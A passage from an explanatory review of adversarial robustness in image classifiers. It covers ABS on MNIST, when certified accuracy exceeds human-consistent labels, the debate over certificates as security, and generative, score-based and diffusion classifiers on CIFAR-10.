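| Few pixels | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| l-infinity 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| l-infinity 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% |

ABS recognised the new digit less often than the undefended network in every row. The samples are small, though, and 14% of 21 images is three images. The choice of undefended network also matters, since the one in the 2019 version reached 54% on the few-pixel changes, slightly below ABS. The result for Binary ABS is clearer and has an obvious cause. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that strokes fainter than 0.5 disappear when a classifier rounds its input, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

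These results are consistent with the ratings in *Controversial stimuli*, where images didn't have to stay close to a real digit and ABS did well because it required something like a whole digit. Here, every image stays close to a real digit, and ABS often kept the old label when people had already switched to the new one.

### When is higher certified accuracy worse?

Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the length of the shortest change that makes people read the image x as a different digit. If a correctly labelled image x is certified for a radius larger than ε*(x), the classifier must make an error within that radius. People read at least one image there as a different digit, but the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives it the original label.

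Certified accuracy can therefore be too high. At a given radius, let C be the certified accuracy and H the share of images that some permitted change turns into another digit. The two groups of images must overlap if they add up to more than 100%, so

**share of images with a guaranteed error ≥ C + H − 100%**

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified at 87% for l-infinity 0.4. If the hand-edited images are representative, H is at least 88% at this radius, and at least 75% of the images have a guaranteed error. With only 50 edited images, the margin of error is about 9 points. Consistent with this, the network disagreed with people on 88% of the hand-edited images. On all 100 automatically edited images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original label, which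 no longer fits many of the edited images.

Such a network can still be accurate on ordinary test images because MNIST is very uniform. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after l-infinity changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against larger l-infinity changes made networks agree with people less often on the altered images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training improved agreement, but an undefended network still agreed with people more often than those trained against large changes.

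Neither study altered MNIST digits within an l2 limit, so H is unknown at the radii used for ABS. The few-pixel changes are too large in l2 to determine H at a radius of 1.5. They altered a median of 25 pixels, so if each pixel changed by 0.5 to 1, a typical change had an l2 length of 2.5 to 5. At 1.5, the correct label probably changes only for digits that were already ambiguous.

At larger radii, it is less certain that an altered image's original label is still correct. If the adversarial examples for ABS really do lie between two digits, then a change of 2.3, the median adversarial distance in the ABS paper, is enough to make the correct label doubtful for about half of the images. A classifier with much higher certified accuracy at that radius might be ignoring changes that people would notice. Researchers would need to ask people to label images altered by 2.5 or 3 before treating higher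 certified accuracy at those radii as progress.

### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate guarantees a stable label, not a correct one. A classifier that gives all images the same label would have a certificate for every one. An attacker could also alter a 4 until the classifier labels it a 9, then keep altering it until the 9 has a certified radius of 0.5. The user would see a 9 with a valid certificate. Researchers can leave this case out of the certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but a user doesn't know the true label.

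Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already described a way to use certificates that answers this objection. The system rejects every image whose certified radius is smaller than the attacker's limit. If the limit is 1.5, it rejects the 9 in the example. If it accepts an altered image, the original lies within the certified radius, so the attack has not changed the label. Cullen and colleagues concede that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to respect the limit, but add that it may have been wrong from the start. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether real attackers respect such a limit.

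An attacker can also make the system reject an image without changing its label. An image with a true radius of 2.0 keeps its label when an attacker moves it by 1.5, but it may then be only 0.5 from the boundary, where the system will reject it. To guarantee an answer under attack, the original would need a radius of 3.0. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit rejections to make a system less useful. They also consider smoothing too slow for checking every input and recommend Lipschitz bounds instead.

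Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within an l2 limit, but Mangal and colleagues treat robustness within such a limit as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes isn't safe. They add that nobody can write down what it means for two images to look alike to people. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

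Tramèr and colleagues prove something close to this last point. If a distance measure always put two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits, one could classify every image perfectly by storing one example of each digit and picking the closest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the recognition problem. Mangal and colleagues conclude that researchers should work with simple distances, which at least allow proofs, but Tramèr and colleagues suspect that robustness within such distances may never lead to robustness against arbitrary adversarial examples.

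The strongest argument for certificates is that certified accuracy is a lower limit, which ends the cycle in which a new attack defeats each new defence. Mangal and colleagues assume in their proof of this limit that the correct label never changes within the radius. The hand-edited digits show that this assumption is false for most MNIST images at l-infinity 0.4, so the argument holds only at radii small enough to leave the digit intact.

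Cullen and colleagues reply that attackers can also use changes the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating the image. Certificates may even help attackers, who can skip searching within a published radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the radii.

Partial protection may still be better than none. But Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards, so that certificates become "security theater". They support this prediction about users' behaviour by analogy with data privacy, not with a study of people who use certificates.

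Their call for carefully checked code has firmer support. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes three exploitable flaws in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. One was a bug in how the certifier calculated Lipschitz constants for networks with very small weights. An attacker could publish such a network, and anyone who checked it with this certifier would get certificates for images that were not robust. The researchers demonstrated the bug on an undefended MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. The second flaw was also a programming error, and the third came from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

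## Does the approach work beyond MNIST?

ABS performed poorly in a preliminary experiment on photographs. Schott and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It classified only 54% of the test images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks, so it got almost half of them wrong even without an attack. Schott and colleagues suggested using better generative models, such as flow-based ones, and better training procedures.

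### Why photographs are harder

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested flow-based classifiers. A flow model converts an image into a latent vector through reversible steps, which gives an exact likelihood, whereas ABS only approximates it. Each class has its own normal distribution in the latent space, and Bayes' rule gives the label. Trained for likelihood alone, the classifier reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but 56.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is close to ABS's 54%, which suggests that the particular autoencoders in ABS weren't the main problem.

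Fetaya and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective, which splits into two parts:

**−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)**

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to describe its label once the image is known. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the second part. The first part is far larger, about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR-10 image at the 3.47 bits per pixel value that the flow model achieved. Training can therefore gain much more from modelling grass or sky slightly better than from learning which animal is in the image.

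Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.2%, but encoding an image then took 3.54 bits per value instead of 3.47, or about 215 more bits per image. The label carries only 3.3 bits of information, so training for likelihood alone would not favour this change.

The label is also only a tiny part of an MNIST image's description, but it determines much more of the image than it does in a photograph. If you know that an MNIST image shows a 1, you can predict most of its pixels from the average 1, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat tells you little about where the cat is, how it is posed or what is behind it.

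An invented example shows how this affects a classifier that compares reconstruction errors, as ABS does. Suppose the frog decoder reproduces a frog with a squared error of 5 and the grass around it with an error of 60. The deer decoder reproduces the frog less accurately, with an error of 9, but it was trained on more grass and reproduces the grass with an error of 50. The deer decoder has the lower total error, 59 against 65, so the classifier labels the image a deer.

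Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which made the background harder to model without making the digits harder to tell apart. A flow model trained with extra weight on the label still classified 98% of the digits correctly. But when the researchers blended two images of different digits, the model no longer gave the blend a lower likelihood than the originals, just as on CIFAR-10. Blurring the backgrounds made the images easier to model again. MNIST is thus an unusually favourable case for this kind of classifier both because its backgrounds are empty and because digits have simple shapes.

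### What attacks did to the flow models

A generative classifier can also reject images whose likelihood is too low, and Fetaya and colleagues tested whether this protects it. They used Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based l2 attack and the Boundary attack, which needs no gradient. The table gives the share of attacks that caused an error without being rejected, for two versions of the model. The l2 radius was 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

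| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ignoring the rejection rule | 0% to 1% | 0% |
| Boundary, ignoring the rejection rule | 36% to 43% | 67% to 72% |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted to the rejection rule | 14% to 17% | 3% to 6% |
| Boundary, adapted to the rejection rule | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted Boundary attack succeeded every time, at less than a tenth of the MNIST radius. The gradient attack succeeded at most 6% of the time, so testing with it alone would have overstated the defence's robustness.

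The same attack succeeded 0% of the time on MNIST, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because the version that ignored the rejection rule succeeded up to 43% of the time. The adapted version starts from a real image of another digit and has to reach the original without passing through images that the model would reject. Fetaya and colleagues checked how often a straight path between two images avoids rejection throughout. Only 0.5% of 1,487 paths did on MNIST, compared with all 1,179 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test photographs.

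They also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can still be easy to attack. Suppose almost all examples of class A lie in a thin shell just outside a ball, and a few lie inside it. Even fewer examples of class B lie in the ball, and the rest are far away. The model spreads class A evenly over the ball and the shell together. In many dimensions this is nearly correct, because the shell holds almost all of that volume. In 784 dimensions, if the shell's thickness is a tenth of the ball's radius, the ball holds less than one part in 10³² of the volume.

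The model therefore expects almost no class A examples in the ball and labels everything there B. An attacker can cause an error by pushing almost any example of A slightly inwards, which also raises the example's likelihood. This construction is artificial and doesn't imply that ABS has the same weakness. But it rules out a general proof that a sufficiently accurate generative model must be robust, so a guarantee has to be derived for the particular classifier, as the estimated radii for ABS are.

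### One generator for all classes

Ju and Wagner's E-ABS (2020) extended ABS to more complex images. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, describes two obstacles. The first is that a powerful generator can reconstruct images unlike any it was trained on, which makes its reconstruction error a poor guide to the class. The thesis reports a remedy that allowed generative classifiers to move from digits to structured colour images. The second obstacle, which arises on CIFAR-10 and the photographs of ImageNet, is measuring the similarity between an image and its reconstruction.

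The first obstacle is that reproducing a photograph requires a long latent vector, and Chen, Xie and Zhu found that longer latent vectors made ABS less robust on MNIST. A longer vector makes it easier for the model of a wrong class to reproduce the image too.

*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) replaces the ten decoders with a single generator that takes the class as an input. For each class, the method searches for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to the input image, using 10 random starts with 200 gradient steps each. This takes 20,000 generator evaluations per image across the ten classes, about a quarter as many as ABS. As in ABS, the score includes a penalty for unusual latent vectors. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered MNIST images from 97.5% to 86.7%.

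They also tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing. The table compares it with adversarial training at l-infinity radius 0.3. Alirezaei and Tasdizen took the adversarial training results from an earlier paper.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, unaltered images | 97.5% | 84.5% |
| Inversion, under PGD | 85.8% | 36.9% |
| Adversarial training, under PGD | 92.0% | 71.7% |

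The method lost more than half of its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, even though its images, like MNIST's, are small, greyscale and free of backgrounds. Adversarial training did better on both datasets.

The 85.8% on MNIST is probably too high. ABS classifies in much the same way, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 8% at this radius. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which also compares pixels by l2 distance, kept 22%. Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their classifier has a usable gradient because the input image appears directly in the distance being minimised. This is also true of ABS, but an attack can still fail to use such a gradient well. The only attacks they ran with full knowledge of the model were PGD and a single-step gradient attack. Both rely on the gradient, so both would be weakened if the search makes it noisy.

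### Score-based classifiers

Later work overcame the poor accuracy on photographs. The classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a comparable ordinary network reached 95.42%. Lukas Schott was also a lead author of the ABS paper.

A score-based model learns to remove a little noise from an image at every noise level. Following these small steps from an image to pure noise gives the image's likelihood. Training one model per class, as in ABS, was unstable because each model saw only a tenth of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a single model with the class as an input, calculated the image's likelihood under each class and picked the class with the highest likelihood.

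They then attacked it with PGD. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so they used only 216 images. They calculated the gradients directly and checked them against numerical estimates. The attack succeeded on every image, both at l2 radius 0.5 and at l-infinity radius 8/255. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each value by about 0.009, or about 2 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The small sample hardly matters, because if the classifier had been robust on even 2% of images, the attack would have had only about a 1% chance of succeeding on all 216.

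The result also rules out one explanation for the flow models' failure. Zimmermann and colleagues' model gave blends of two photographs a lower likelihood than real photographs, as it should, but was still not robust.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer two other explanations. On MNIST, the l2 distance between images is a fairly good guide to whether they show the same digit, but on photographs it agrees poorly with human perception. Their model's latent space also has as many dimensions as the image, so there is no short latent vector to limit what the model can produce. Both explanations fit the evidence on ABS. The nearest-neighbour classifier did well on MNIST using only l2 distance, and ABS lost robustness as its latent vectors gained dimensions. But Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test either explanation by changing one property while keeping the other fixed.

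The model was also only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on photographs with common kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, scoring 76.2% compared with 74.4%. Without the types of noise that a denoiser should handle well, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 80.2% compared with 75.7%.

### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are closely related to score-based models. A diffusion classifier uses them differently. It adds random noise to the image, asks the model to remove the noise on the assumption that the image belongs to a given class, and measures how close the result is to the original. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, write the score for class y, up to constants, as

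**score_y(x) = −Σ_t w_t · E ‖h(x + σ_t ε, σ_t, y) − x‖²**

Here h is the denoising network, ε is random normal noise, σ_t is the noise level at step t, and w_t is that level's weight. E is the average over the noise.

As in ABS, the predicted class is the one with the best reconstruction. But the ABS decoder has to produce the whole image from 8 numbers, while the denoiser starts from a noisy copy of the image, in which much of the background is still visible. Chen, Dong and colleagues use the same noisy copies for every class, which reduces random variation in the comparison. This probably also helps with the problem that Fetaya and colleagues described, because errors in reproducing the grass are similar for the frog and the deer and largely cancel.

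An average over normal noise can't change abruptly when the image moves slightly. Chen, Dong and colleagues used this to derive a Lipschitz constant for the classifier and certify its robustness. The certified l2 radius can never exceed 0.39 for their model and averaged 0.156, far below the distances at which adaptive attacks had succeeded. The bound is loose because its proof, like the one for ABS, assumes that a single change harms the correct class and helps its rival as much as possible at the same time.

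They obtained larger radii by adding randomized smoothing, which requires a classifier that can label noisy images. To get one, they had the diffusion model estimate how likely the noisy image itself is under each class. In the second of their two versions, the model first removes the noise without using a class label. It then adds more noise, denoises again for each class, and picks the class whose results stay closest to the first denoised image.

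| l2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 91.2% |
| 0.25 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% |

At radius 0.5, the smoothed diffusion classifier has a certified accuracy of 70.7%, while attacks reduced Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier to 0%. By the comparison rule, the smoothed classifier is clearly more robust. Both classifiers have a good model of the data, so a good model is not enough for robustness. Smoothing accounts for at least part of the difference, and it would give the same guarantee to any classifier that labelled noisy images equally well. The generative model helps because it labels noisy images well without special training, and the resulting certified accuracies are 4 to 6 points higher than the previous best among the methods that Chen, Dong and colleagues compared.

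### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Results for diffusion classifiers without a certificate are harder to trust because these classifiers combine random noise with a long computation, and both can cause gradient masking. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, credit them with adversarial robustness, but point out that the computation grows with the number of classes and makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical. Chen, Dong and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of 1,000 on ImageNet, partly by discarding unlikely classes early. RobustBench excludes diffusion classifiers for the same reasons that would exclude ABS.

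Related defences have lost much of their apparent robustness under better attacks. Diffusion purification, like Defense-GAN, cleans an image before an ordinary network classifies it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found earlier work had overestimated the robustness gains from diffusion models, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests. Huang and colleagues re-tested another defence, which trains a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. The defence's accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged gradients over the random noise.

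When they held the noise fixed, a classifier on such features was more robust to very small changes than an ordinary network, but not competitive with adversarial training. They therefore used the features to guide the adversarial training of an ordinary classifier. Together with up to 50 million generated training images, this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unlike ABS, which classifies with its generative models, this method needs the generative model only during training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

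The case for generative classifiers may be stronger outside adversarial robustness. *Generative Classifiers* (2025) reports that diffusion-based image classifiers scale better than ordinary ones when test data differ from the training data. Resisting an attacker who searches for the worst possible change is a different problem. Zimmermann and colleagues' model did slightly better on noisy images but failed completely against such an attacker.

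### Certificates in a better distance

If l2 distance is the problem on photographs, a natural response is to replace it. Voráček and Hein replaced it in their prototype classifier with a perceptual distance, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 80.3% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 40.5% against changes measured in that distance.

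It had almost no robustness to l2 changes of 0.5. The two results are compatible, because the network that measures perceptual distance is sensitive to small pixel changes. A change that is small in l2 can be large in perceptual distance and so fall outside the certificate.

Certificates that appeared in May 2026, based on Gaussian mixtures in the latent spaces of pretrained networks, raise the same issue. A guarantee for latent vectors covers changes to the pixels only if one also knows how much the network can stretch distances. As in SPLITZ, a safe distance of R around the latent vector becomes R/L around the image, where L is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances near the image.

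Khan and colleagues trained their November 2026 prototype model to keep L small, but checked L only at randomly sampled points. If R is 1.2 and the largest stretch found in the samples is 2, the formula gives a radius of 0.6. But if the network stretches distances by a factor of 6 in a direction the samples missed, a change of 0.2 could alter the label. The theorem is still correct, but its premise is false for such a network, so the radius of 0.6 is not guaranteed.

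Randomized smoothing can base a guarantee on random samples because it only needs the share of noisy copies that get a certain label, and statistics can put a confidence bound on a share. L is a maximum, so a rare exception can change it completely. If the network exceeds the limit in 0.1% of the region around an image, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing that part, which an attacker would deliberately search for.
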